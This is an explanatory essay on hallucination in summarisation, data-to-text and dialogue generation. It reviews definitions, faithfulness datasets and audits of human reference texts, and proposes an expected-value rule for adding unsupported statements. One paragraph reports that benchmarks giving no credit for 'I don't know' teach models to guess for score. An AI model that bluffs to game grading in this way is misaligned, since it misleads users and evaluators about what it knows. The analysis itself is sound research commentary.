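# Why hallucination tolerance differs across summarisation, data-to-text and dialogue generation

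## The three tasks and the claim about tolerance

In natural language generation, an artificial intelligence program takes in a document, a table or a user's message and writes prose in response. Sometimes the prose contains statements that the input does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on hallucination across several tasks in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They wrote that tolerance for it is very low when a program summarises a document or describes data, and higher when it holds a conversation.

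Abstractive summarisation shortens a document in new words instead of copying its sentences. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses a short passage about vaccines as its running example. In the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, once scientists have sequenced the virus's DNA, found candidate vaccines and run successful trials. Scientists also think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready within the year, though trials have begun. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" would be an acceptable, if thin, summary of the passage.

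Data-to-text generation means describing tables, database records or other structured data in prose, such as weather reports, sports news and short biographies. *Sketch and Refine* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with a four-row table about Thaila Ayala that gives her name, birthplace (Brazil), birth date (14 April 1986) and two occupations (actress and model). In one of the paper's sample outputs, Ayala "is an actress, model and singer", although singing is not in the table. Another sample is incomplete because it omits Brazil, but everything in it is supported by the table.

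Dialogue generation means replying to a person, given the conversation so far. In task-oriented dialogue, the program completes a set task, such as booking a hotel from a database. Open-domain dialogue has no set topic or task. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a program with a persona, a few facts about the character it plays. The character owns two cats and teaches at a middle school. When the user asks about pets, the program replies that it has none and asks whether the user plays any sports. The reply is good small talk, but it contradicts the persona.

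### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Evaluators check each output against its source, which is the document in summarisation, the data in data-to-text, and the conversation so far in dialogue, sometimes together with a persona or a passage of background knowledge. An output is faithful when it agrees with its source. A hallucination is any content in the output that the source does not support, even if it is true. Factuality is a separate property, agreement with the world. Researchers use these terms loosely. Pagnoni and colleagues, for instance, treat the article as the "world" and so use "factuality" for agreement with the article.

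Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds and borrow the vaccine passage to illustrate them. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or misrepresents the source. "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019" is intrinsic because the passage says this about the Ebola vaccine. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is extrinsic because the passage says trials are under way but doesn't name a country, so a reader can't tell from the passage alone whether the claim is true.

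An extrinsic hallucination can still be true. Li and colleagues class the sentence about China as factual and its denial, that China did not start trials, as non-factual. Neither sentence can be checked against the passage, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the world. Content that is missing from the source but true in the world is called factual hallucination, and much of the disagreement over tolerance concerns it.

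The same division applies to dialogue. In another example from Ji and colleagues, a database lists the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced. Saying that the hotel is in a "high" price range is an intrinsic hallucination, while saying that it is in San Diego is extrinsic, because the record gives no city. They also classify as intrinsic an error from a chat about tennis, where a program given a passage on Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and other players says it likes "Roger Nadal".

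### The claim and its qualifications

In a few lines comparing the tasks, Ji and colleagues say that summarisation, data-to-text and dialogue differ mainly in what serves as the source and how much hallucination the task tolerates. They call tolerance "very low/strict" in summarisation and data-to-text "because it is essential to provide faithful generation". They call it relatively higher in dialogue because a good system needs "not only faithfulness but also engagingness", above all in open-domain chat. Engagement here means how far a conversation holds a user's interest, which researchers usually measure by ratings or by willingness to continue.

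The survey's reason for strictness comes close to restating the need for it. Elsewhere, the survey gives a more concrete reason, which is that invented content in a summary of a patient's information form could put the patient at risk. That danger is real, but it comes from the medical setting at least as much as from summarising, since a chatbot that invented a drug dose would be dangerous in the same way.

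Ji and colleagues give a second reason for tolerating more hallucination in dialogue, which is that a reply has to bring in something from outside the conversation rather than merely repeat it. If a user asks a program for its favourite tennis player without supplying a background passage, any name it gives will be absent from the source unless someone has already mentioned it. Under a strict reading of the definition, much ordinary small talk would count as extrinsic hallucination. Part of the extra tolerance may therefore come from applying to chat a definition that fits summaries better.

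Ji and colleagues also note that an open-domain dialogue system usually has no connection to outside resources, which makes it almost impossible to verify its statements. They add that researchers discussed hallucination in dialogue more actively once they had built knowledge-grounded tasks, in which the speaker has a passage or a set of facts to draw on. This suggests that some of the earlier leniency came from having nothing to check statements against.

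In the survey, Ji and colleagues also limit the hallucination they accept in chat, though not quite consistently. In a discussion of future research, they accept a certain level of hallucination from chit-chat models "as long as it is factual". In the chapter on dialogue, they accept it as long as it involves no "severe factual issues". A chatbot that misdated a film by a year would fail the first test and presumably pass the second. Neither test allows a chatbot to contradict itself. They treat self-contradiction as a known shortcoming of chatbots, and their example is a program that gives different names in answer to "What is your name?" and "May I ask your name?"

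Ji and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether factual hallucinations are desirable in summaries, and they themselves think that such additions could improve some summaries. The tasks therefore differ less than the headline claim implies. Contradicting the source is a fault in every task, while true additions are acceptable in chat and disputed in summaries. The clearest remaining difference is in the treatment of minor additions that are false or uncheckable, which the looser of the two tests for chat would allow.

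### What the cited works contain

Ji and colleagues support the claim with references, but none of these appears to report how much hallucination anyone was willing to accept.

For summarisation, the reference is the paper by Pagnoni and colleagues. They state as a norm that a summary should contain only what a reader can deduce from the original text, and they classify everything else as an "out of article" error. Their annotators marked each sentence of 2,250 machine-written summaries as factual or not and sorted the errors by type. This carefully measures how often programs break the norm, but nobody asked the annotators how much a given error would bother them. Pagnoni and colleagues do remark that some factual errors matter more than others.

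The claim for data-to-text rests on three papers. In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a collection of tables paired with one-sentence descriptions. They started from real Wikipedia sentences and had annotators delete every phrase that the chosen table cells did not support. One original sentence included the sprinter Gabriele Becker's German under-23 title at 100 metres and her appearance at the 1995 World Championships. The table covered only international competitions, so the annotator cut the title and kept the appearance. The deleted phrase may well have been true, but under the instructions that did not matter. This is a clear case of strictness, but the dataset's designers imposed it as a rule.

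Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) come closest to an argument in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*. They reason that the text should be as faithful to the table as possible because the table is the only input, and they aim for what a person with no outside knowledge would write from it. They also call unfaithful text "harmful in practical uses", but don't measure any harm. The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues takes faithfulness as a goal from the outset. Its five annotators scored 100 sampled cases from 0 to 4 for fluency, coverage of the table and correctness. Such scores can be used to rank systems by faithfulness, but not to determine what score a reader would tolerate.

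For dialogue, the main reference is a literature review by Huang, Zhu and Gao (2019), *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, which supports the point about engagement. A ticket-booking program has a well-defined aim, to collect the necessary details in as few turns as possible, whereas Huang and colleagues define the aim of an open-domain system as maximising "long-term user engagement". But they do not infer that hallucination is acceptable in such a system. They ask for consistent behaviour because users will not otherwise trust the system, and they call grounding in knowledge crucial. On this account, faithfulness, or a good part of it, helps keep people talking. Their examples of failure include a program that claims to be a boy and then, one question later, a girl. In another, a user mentions coming from Shanghai, and the program replies that it comes from Beijing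 and that they are therefore from the same city. Ji and colleagues would class at least the first of these as an intrinsic hallucination.

The other reference for dialogue, *VScript* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), is an odd choice because it does not involve a user in conversation with a program. It describes a program that writes film scripts in a chosen genre, such as crime or romance, and matches them with video clips. Six of its nine authors also worked on the survey. To produce the characters' lines, the researchers took conversations paired with summaries and trained a model to expand each summary into the full conversation. Such a model has to invent, since most of what the characters say is not in the summary, but invention in a screenplay misleads nobody. Human judges compared the program's scripts with those of a simpler system on format, fluency and logical consistency. They preferred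 the program's scripts in 54 per cent of cases and the simpler system's in 27 per cent.

The claim appears to rest on descriptions of what each task is for, but it may still be right. Ji and colleagues had read widely, and specialists often know the norms of their field before anyone measures them. Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between tasks in which the input contains everything the output needs, such as summarisation and table description, and open-ended tasks, such as dialogue, in which the program must create new information. For open-ended tasks, they define faithfulness as agreement with world knowledge instead of agreement with the input. On that view, the standard for dialogue is different but not necessarily more lenient.

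A more recent review gives some indirect evidence about research practice. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged machine output for hallucinations. Summarisation accounted for 31 of them, data-to-text for nine and dialogue for six. The low figure for dialogue doesn't establish that its researchers care less about hallucinations, because data-to-text, supposedly one of the strict tasks, has a similarly low count, and the counts also depend on how much work each field produces and how the reviewers searched. The criteria used in the studies are more informative. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion across all tasks, and only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge. Dialogue researchers who look for hallucinations therefore seem mostly to use the same criterion as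 everyone else, though six studies are too few to settle it.

### Whose tolerance

Ji and colleagues do not specify whose tolerance they mean, and the word "tolerance" can refer to at least three things. It can be a research convention about what scholars count as an error and try to eliminate, such as the deletion rule in ToTTo. It can be a developer's rule about what a product may do, such as whether a hotel-booking program may add a remark about the neighbourhood that is not in its database. It can also be a user's attitude, meaning what a reader or chat partner will accept.

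These three can differ. A reader may welcome a true background fact that an annotator would mark as a hallucination. A user may enjoy a conversation full of invented claims without noticing any, but this is hardly tolerance in the usual sense, since people can only forgive errors they know about. The reasons in the survey concern the properties a system ought to have, so they bear most directly on conventions and developers' rules. They include little about users beyond the assumption that people want to be engaged. Evidence on all three comes from audits of human writing, counts of errors in machine output, controlled experiments on engagement and accuracy, and studies of users and deployed products.

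## What counts as the source of truth in each task

To count hallucinations, researchers must decide what to check an output against, and they do not always say what they chose. In 11 of the papers they reviewed, Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell which source the evaluators had used. The choice can determine whether an output counts as a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine giving a program a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes's home at 221B Baker Street and asking where Holmes lives. If the program answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the answer is a hallucination when checked against the passage but correct when checked against the real world.

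Liu and colleagues want every evaluator to specify the reference world (whatever settles what is true), the view (the part of that world the program has access to) and the conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). Together, these determine whether each claim in the output counts as true, false or unknown. For a summary, the reference world is the document, the program has access to all of it, and no outside knowledge overrides it. For a factual question with no accompanying text, the reference world is the real world, and the program has only its memory to draw on. Their four worked examples do not include small talk, which is harder to fit into the scheme.

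### Support from a document or a table

Ji and colleagues adopt the definition of hallucination in summaries that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A summary is hallucinated if it contains any word or run of words that the document does not support. Paraphrases count as supported, as does anything a reader can infer from the document.

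Maynez and colleagues' running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One program's summary called the Labour candidate, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor but does not say that Khan had held it, so they class the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination. Another program dated the election to 2016, as did the human-written summary published with the article. The date is right, but it counts as a hallucination because it appears nowhere in the article.

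How much a reader may infer from a source is a matter of judgement. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a sentence as attributable to a source if an ordinary hearer would agree with the statement "According to [the source], [the sentence]". If a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, a hearer would accept that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out. A harder case is a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, when the sentence to be checked is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the hearer has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and to fail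 any output that misled by leaving out context. They used the same test for summaries, descriptions of tables and answers in conversation.

Ji and colleagues illustrate data-to-text errors with a basketball table. It gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins, 5 losses and 108 points in the latest game, and the Denver Nuggets 10 wins, 13 losses and 96 points. A program generates a sentence in which the Rockets "(18-4)" defeated the Nuggets "(10-13)" by 108-96 on Saturday. The word "defeated" is not in the table, but it follows from the points. "18-4" contradicts the five losses, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. The program adds that Houston "has won two straight games and six of their last seven". This is an extrinsic hallucination because the table gives only totals, not the order of results, and so can neither confirm nor contradict it.

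Other researchers would want to know whether Houston had in fact won two straight. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, discuss a basketball report which states that the Phoenix Suns will play their next game away to the Boston Celtics. The program was guessing, because it had no information about the next game, but Thomson and Reiter would mark the sentence as an error only if the Suns were due to play someone else. If the data recorded only that the Memphis Grizzlies were at home, they would let a program write that the game took place in Memphis, except in the rare case that it had not. They think this standard is closer to what users want and note that annotators who know the sport find it easier to apply, though they acknowledge that others disagree. ToTTo's annotators followed the opposite rule and deleted phrases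 the table did not support, whether or not they were true, so two groups in a supposedly strict field use different sources of truth.

Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations. With the table as the reference world, "won two straight" is unknown, so it is an error only if the evaluator assumes that the source is complete and that the output should leave out whatever the source does. Much of the strictness towards true additions depends on this assumption, which Liu and colleagues make in their own summarisation example by stipulating that the article is a complete account of events.

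### Support in a conversation

For dialogue, *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness formally. The paper starts from conversations in which one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", replies using a sentence or so from Wikipedia. Let K be the set of facts supplied at a given turn and u the wizard's reply. The reply is faithful to K if and only if some non-empty subset Γ of K entails u, meaning that u must be true if everything in Γ is true. This condition doesn't involve the question that prompted the reply, so a reply can be faithful without answering it. Dziri and colleagues treat that as a separate fault, uncooperativeness.

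The survey's tennis example illustrates the definition. One speaker asks another for a favourite player, and the supplied passage names Djokovic as one of the "Big Four" of men's tennis. Besides "Roger Nadal", Ji and colleagues give a second faulty reply, in which the speaker claims to like Djokovic, who has been among the world's top ten singles players. The ranking claim is true, but the passage does not mention rankings, so they class it as extrinsic. They don't comment on the speaker's claim to like Djokovic, although no fact about tennis could entail it and the reply would not answer the question without it.

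Dziri and colleagues' own data raises the same difficulty. In one example, a user who would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The supplied knowledge is a definition of surfing. In the original conversation, the wizard claimed to love surfing. An annotator rewrote the reply so that the wizard says it is a bot and cannot surf, expresses sympathy about the fear of sharks, and paraphrases the definition. This is a more honest reply from a program, but a definition of surfing does not entail that the speaker is a bot or is sorry. Dziri and colleagues had asked annotators to express sympathy when a user mentioned a misfortune. Even a dataset built for faithfulness has to depart from the formal definition to sound like conversation.

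Other evaluators write such exceptions into their rules. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge whether long answers stick to a supplied document. The instructions for two of the three judges exempt opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. In the sample the judges are given, "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support from a text about apples and bananas. Rashkin and colleagues exclude questions from their definition because a question does not state anything that a source could confirm. These exceptions hardly matter in summarisation, since few summaries contain greetings or questions, but they can cover most of a chat reply.

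The definition has a more basic problem when nobody supplies any knowledge. If K is empty, it has no non-empty subset, so no reply can be faithful, including "hello". Dziri and colleagues removed conversations in which the wizard had no passage and relied on personal knowledge. That was sensible for their purpose, but much ordinary chat also relies on personal knowledge rather than a passage.

Open chat also allows many different good replies. Summarisation does too, since ten editors might write ten good summaries of one article, but the article limits what all ten can contain. In open chat, someone asked about a favourite tennis player can name a fifth player, recall a match or change the subject. Any of these replies could fail the entailment test and still be good. But the claim about Djokovic's ranking is either true or false, and without a passage that covers it, an evaluator has to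 check it against outside sources, which takes more work.

### The argument for strictness

Maynez and colleagues distinguish the tasks more sharply than the survey does. Open-ended generation, or producing a natural continuation of some text, "requires the model to hallucinate text". Summarisation and data-to-text are not open-ended, so a program has to be faithful to its source, or factual, or both. The contrast is sound for fiction, their main example of open-ended generation, because a story has to contain things that were not in its opening line. It fits conversation less well, because a chatbot has to add material but its users may take some of it as information.

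The contrast also leaves open why additions to a summary do harm. One possible reason is that people read a summary to avoid reading its source, so they are unlikely to go back and check. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, report that an experienced annotator can need 30 minutes to fact-check a 300-word paragraph generated from data. Most people could read the paragraph in a minute or two. Thomson and Reiter estimate that checking one such story with paid workers costs about $30 and also takes half an hour of a researcher's time. These amounts are for a thorough audit and do not show how often readers check a single figure, but a reader who had to audit every report would be better off reading the table.

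A second answer concerns attribution. Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators whether they could accurately put "the provided news article says" in front of a summary. Readers plausibly supply a similar phrase themselves. If so, each sentence of a summary claims both that something is true and that the document reports it. The date 2016 in the London summary is correct, but the article doesn't report it, so a student who cited the article for the date would be citing it wrongly.

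If the worry is that readers will believe something false, a true addition is harmless and may help. It is still a fault if the worry is that readers will attribute it to the document, though the writer can fix this by marking it as background. Maynez and colleagues side with the first view. They point out that people naturally draw on background knowledge when they summarise, that a good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience may need to explain things the article took for granted. They accept hallucinations that improve a summary, provided these are factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. Attribution seems to matter more when a reader will quote or act on the document itself, as with a contract or a witness statement, but the case for banning true additions from a one-line news summary is weak.

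### When an unsupported statement is worth making

A writer, human or machine, seldom knows for certain that an addition is true. Suppose that a statement is true with probability p. Including it brings a gain b if it is true and a cost c if it is false, both relative to leaving it out. The expected value of including it is then pb − (1 − p)c. This is positive when p(b + c) is greater than c, which gives the rule:

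**include the statement only if p > c/(b + c).**

How likely a statement needs to be true depends only on the ratio of the harm an error does to the good a truth does. If the two are equal, the statement needs to be more than 50 per cent likely to be true, and if the harm is nine times the good, more than 90 per cent.

The table applies the rule to additions of the kind discussed above. Its numbers are invented, except for 0.78, which is the share of games the Rockets have won (18 out of 23). A program might use that share as a rough estimate of the chance that they won their previous game.

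| Output | Unsupported statement | p | b | c | Threshold | Include? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a news article | The election is in 2016 | 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Basketball report for fans | Houston also won its previous game | 0.78 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | Yes |
| The same report for gamblers | Houston also won its previous game | 0.78 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | No |
| Chat about tennis | Djokovic has been in the top ten | 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | Yes |
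| Chat about a trip to the beach | There are no sharks at this beach | 0.90 | 2 | 98 | 0.98 | No |

The two basketball reports belong to the same task and contain the same sentence, but the program should include it in only one. The two chats differ even more. The program assigns higher confidence to its answer about sharks than to its answer about Djokovic, but it should withhold the shark answer because a swimmer might rely on it.

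The rule also explains the one standard that all the tasks share, which is that the output should almost never contradict a trusted source. If the table is reliable, the Rockets' record is almost certainly not 18-4, so "18-4" fails the rule unless an error would do almost no harm.

As it stands, the rule lets the year into the news summary, but a strict annotator would leave it out. We can account for this by adding a penalty, a, for misattribution, which applies whether or not the statement is true, because the document doesn't contain it either way. The gain from a true addition falls to b − a and the penalty for a false one rises to c + a, so the threshold becomes (c + a)/(b + c). With a = 1 in the first row, the threshold is exactly 1, and even a statement certain to be true is not worth adding. In general, when the misattribution penalty is at least as large as the value of a true addition,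 the writer should add nothing, which is the rule the ToTTo annotators followed. Strict faithfulness is therefore a special case of weighing gains against penalties.

Chat may need an adjustment in the other direction. If saying nothing new makes the conversation dull, and this carries a penalty d that b and c do not already include, the threshold drops to (c − d)/(b + c). This states the survey's point about engagement more exactly. But in the beach example, the penalty for a dull reply would have to exceed 8 units, four times the value of a correct answer, for the reassurance about sharks to be worth the risk.

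Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same rule through test design in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Setting b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) in the rule above gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it should be 3 points, but the paper misprints it as 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds.

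Kalai and colleagues choose a threshold and work out the penalty from it, whereas a developer would start from the harm an error does and work out the threshold. They consider the second approach ideal in principle but impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They do not list the type of task among these factors. They also found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which is equivalent to setting c at zero and makes any guess worthwhile. The tests cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and nobody would call their makers tolerant of errors, but a model trained to score well on them would still learn to guess.

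Both versions simplify by treating each statement in isolation, although one absurd error can discredit everything around it. They also need a reasonable estimate of p, and an overconfident program will assert too much. They offer only a choice between asserting and staying silent, while Kalai and colleagues note that a speaker can also hedge, leave out a detail or ask a question. "I think Djokovic has been in the top ten" does less harm than the flat assertion if it is wrong. The rule doesn't apply to "I'm sorry to hear that", which is neither true nor false in the relevant sense. It covers the part of a conversation that conveys information and leaves the rest to other standards, such as whether a program should profess feelings at all.

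### What remains of the difference between tasks

The rule does not mention the type of task. Task type matters only to the extent that it goes along with high stakes, misattribution or errors that readers fail to catch. It often does, because people commission summaries and reports to use the information, while much chat about tennis has no consequences. But a fan's match report can be as inconsequential as small talk, and advice about a beach can matter more than either.

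The need for attribution does not closely follow the type of task either. Thomson and Reiter's basketball reports are about a game, and their readers probably don't care which facts came from the score table. Jacovi and colleagues, by contrast, hold some chatty requests to the strictest standard. In one, a user talks about a sister, her dog and the tall buildings in New York, then asks how window-washing robots work. The instructions allow the model to use only the supplied document. That instruction makes the standard strict, and a developer could attach it to any task. This matters more now that one model does all these jobs. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores the same models on how well they keep to a supplied document, answer from memory and answer with the help of a search engine.

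Ease of checking is the consideration that fits the usual view least well. An error does less harm if the reader catches it before acting on it, so c falls as checking gets easier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an uncaught error does 20 units of harm, a caught one does 1, and a true statement brings 1 unit of benefit. If readers catch nine errors in ten, the average harm, c, is 2.9 and the threshold is 0.74. If they catch one in ten, c is 18.1 and the threshold is 0.95. Someone reading a summary can usually open the document, and someone reading a description of a table may have the table on the same page. A user chatting with a program that has no supplied source has nothing comparable to consult, so on this count alone, open chat should face the stricter standard.

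The fact that researchers have nothing to check chat against may partly explain why they are lenient about it, but it doesn't justify the leniency. False statements in chat are more acceptable only if less depends on them. Developers can't assume that in advance, because a conversation about surfing can turn into a question about sharks at any moment.

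## What human writers add when they do these tasks

Researchers train programs on reference texts, which are human-written examples of the desired output, and often score programs by how closely their output matches such texts. If people rarely added anything to summaries but often did in conversation, the difference in tolerance might simply follow human practice. Several teams have gathered evidence on this by checking samples of reference texts against their sources.

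The most closely studied summarisation dataset is XSum, which pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Maynez and colleagues audited its human summaries alongside machine-written ones, and Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited XSum again in *XL-Sum* (2021) to compare it with their own multilingual dataset. In data-to-text, *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examined WikiBio, where the source is a Wikipedia infobox (the panel of facts beside an article) and the reference is the article's first sentence. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) examined RotoWire, which pairs basketball reports with box scores, the tables of team and player statistics.

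Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), some of whom also built FaithDial, carried out the main audit for dialogue in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. They checked three collections of conversations between crowd workers who had passages to draw on: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (about films) and TopicalChat.

| Dataset and audit | Texts judged | What counted as unsupported | Result |
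|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Maynez and colleagues | 500 summary sentences | At least one word that all three annotators marked | 76.9% of sentences |
| XSum, Hasan and colleagues | About 250 summary sentences | Information that either of two annotators could not infer from the article | 71.7% of sentences |
| WikiBio, Dhingra and colleagues | First sentences of biographies | Information that most of three crowd workers could not infer from the infobox | 62% of sentences |
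| RotoWire, Wang | Full match reports | Content with no matching record in the box score | About 40% of content |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, Dziri and colleagues | 200 replies | Wholly or partly unsupported, according to two trained linguistics students | 62.0% of replies |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, Dziri and colleagues | 4,000 replies | The same, according to crowd workers | 74.4% of replies |
| CMU-DoG, Dziri and colleagues | 200 replies | The same, according to the two students | 66.5% of replies |
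| TopicalChat, Dziri and colleagues | 200 replies | The same, according to the two students | 63.9% of replies |

The figure for RotoWire looks low because it is a share of content, not of reports. Wang sorted by hand the 157 unsupported statements in 30 reports, about five per report. The other figures are all between 62 and 77 per cent. Taken at face value, they suggest that people depart from the source about equally often in all three tasks. If so, frequency can't explain why researchers are strict about summaries and data-to-text but lenient about dialogue.

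### How the datasets were made

The BBC opens each article with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. To build XSum, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. But a reporter who has given someone's full name and job in the opening sentence has little reason to repeat them later, so removing that sentence removes those facts from the source.

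Hasan and colleagues' own dataset also comes from the BBC, but they used the bold opening paragraph as the summary and the rest of the page, including picture captions but not the headline, as the source. In the English part, 37.4 per cent of summaries contained something that the source did not support, about half the rate they found in XSum. They don't explain the gap, but keeping more of the page in the source may account for some of it.

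WikiBio is a similar case. According to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), its makers automatically paired 728,321 infoboxes with the first sentences of the corresponding articles. Nobody wrote the sentences from the infoboxes. The sentences average 26 words and the infoboxes 12 entries. In an example from Dhingra and colleagues, the infobox for Michael Dahlquist gives his dates and places of birth and death and lists him as a drummer, while the sentence adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. The band is probably what most readers would want to know about him, but a program given only the infobox cannot supply it.

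Professional sports journalists wrote the RotoWire reports. Wang points out that they combine knowledge of the game with background from sources that are often hard to trace. They were writing for readers who follow the sport, and the box score was only part of what they knew.

The dialogue datasets come closer to the task set for programs, since the workers did have the source in front of them. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset behind FaithDial, the "wizard" had a snippet from Wikipedia. But Rashkin and colleagues note that wizards could use it as they saw fit, because replies were meant to be engaging as well as informative. In CMU-DoG, workers saw a section of a Wikipedia article about a film and either discussed the film or tried to persuade their partner to watch it. Someone recommending a film will naturally say they liked it, which the article can't confirm. TopicalChat's workers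 had facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles, and the two partners sometimes had different facts.

Few, if any, of these writers had been told to include only what the source supported. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that this is why so many reference texts fail their test. The audits are therefore better evidence of what people write when they are free to add things than of what they would write under the rule that researchers apply to programs.

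### What the writers added

In XSum, the additions are mostly background knowledge. Maynez and colleagues found extrinsic hallucinations in 73.1 per cent of the human summaries and intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the article, in 7.4 per cent. The intrinsic cases are less alarming than the term suggests. In the paper's example, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without saying that he holds it, and the summary calls him "President Obama". This counts as an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true and doesn't contradict the article. Hasan and colleagues looked specifically for inconsistencies with the article and found none in their XSum sample.

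Some additions are small. In Hasan and colleagues' own dataset, more than three-quarters of the summaries with unsupported information had additions such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One summary named "President-elect Joe Biden" although the article never used "Joe". XSum's additions seem more substantial, since the passages that Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked in the human summaries averaged about seven words.

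No one knows how many of the additions in XSum's human-written summaries are true. Maynez and colleagues checked the machine summaries against outside sources but left out the human ones, which they described as "presumably factual". That is a reasonable assumption about BBC journalists, but it means that the usual contrast between true human additions and false machine ones rests on measurements of the machine summaries alone.

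In the RotoWire reports that Wang sorted, 44 per cent of the unsupported statements were about history, such as a player's career high or recent average, and 21 per cent were about the schedule, such as the next opponent. Events during the game, such as a winning shot with a second left, made up 15 per cent. Another 15 per cent were judgements drawn from the statistics, such as that one player carried the team. The remaining 6 per cent combined the statistics of several players. Readers could often check a combined total by adding up numbers in the box score, so some of these statements would count as supported under Maynez and colleagues' definition. *Map&Make* (2025), which turns the reports back into tables, also lists recent form, streaks and upcoming fixtures among the material from outside the match.

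In conversation, people add their own opinions, feelings, thoughts and personal experiences, which is rare in news summaries. Dziri and colleagues labelled each reply by what the speaker was doing, using categories from linguistics. They call this kind of addition "disclosure", as distinct from "edification", which means giving information that is in principle objective. Disclosure made up the largest share of hallucinations in all three datasets: 50.9 per cent in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2 per cent in CMU-DoG and 61.5 per cent in TopicalChat.

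In one example, the snippet describes science fiction as a literature of ideas, and the wizard recommends the television series *Fringe* as "incredibly well written". In another, from Rashkin and colleagues, the snippet covers only what and where Kentucky is, and the wizard says that their parents come from there. Unsupported facts are also common. A worker discussing *The Social Network* mentioned that Justin Timberlake is in it, which is true but was not in the passage.

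Personal disclosures are among the most natural things for a human to add to a conversation, but among the worst for a program to copy. Calling a person's account of their own parents a hallucination is odd because the speaker is the best authority on the matter, although Dziri and colleagues note that some workers may have invented a persona. A program that learns from the conversation has no parents, so it is wrong every time it generates a claim that they are from Kentucky. If it learns to add the year of an election, it may get the year right. Opinions are less clear-cut, since a program can at least give reasons for calling a series well written.

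### Whether the rates are really similar

The audits differ in text length and in how they combined annotators' judgements, and both differences affect the comparison. A writer has far fewer chances to add something in a 26-word sentence than in a RotoWire report, which averages 337 words. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to agree on a word, which would tend to lower their figure, while Hasan and colleagues needed only one annotator out of two.

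The choice of judges also has a large effect. The students and the crowd workers who judged Wizard of Wikipedia differed by 12 percentage points. With 200 replies, the margin of error on the students' figure is about 7 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On WikiBio, the crowd workers often disagreed about what an infobox implied. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 for the students judging Wizard of Wikipedia.

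The share of replies with unsupported content depends on whether opinions count. If we set disclosures aside, it falls to roughly 30 per cent in Wizard of Wikipedia, 29 per cent in CMU-DoG and 25 per cent in TopicalChat. This calculation is crude because it wrongly removes any reply that combines an opinion with an unsupported fact. Still, it suggests that people in these conversations may add unsupported facts less often than BBC journalists do in their opening sentences.

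A fairer comparison applies the same test to reference texts from every task. Rashkin and colleagues did this with their "according to" test, using 200 examples from each of four datasets. Their annotators first discarded texts they could not understand on their own. Of the rest, the source fully supported 91.0 per cent in ToTTo, 87.8 per cent in QReCC, 54.1 per cent in CNN/DM and only 15.6 per cent in Wizard of Wikipedia. QReCC consists of conversations in which someone asks a series of factual questions, and CNN/DM is a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights.

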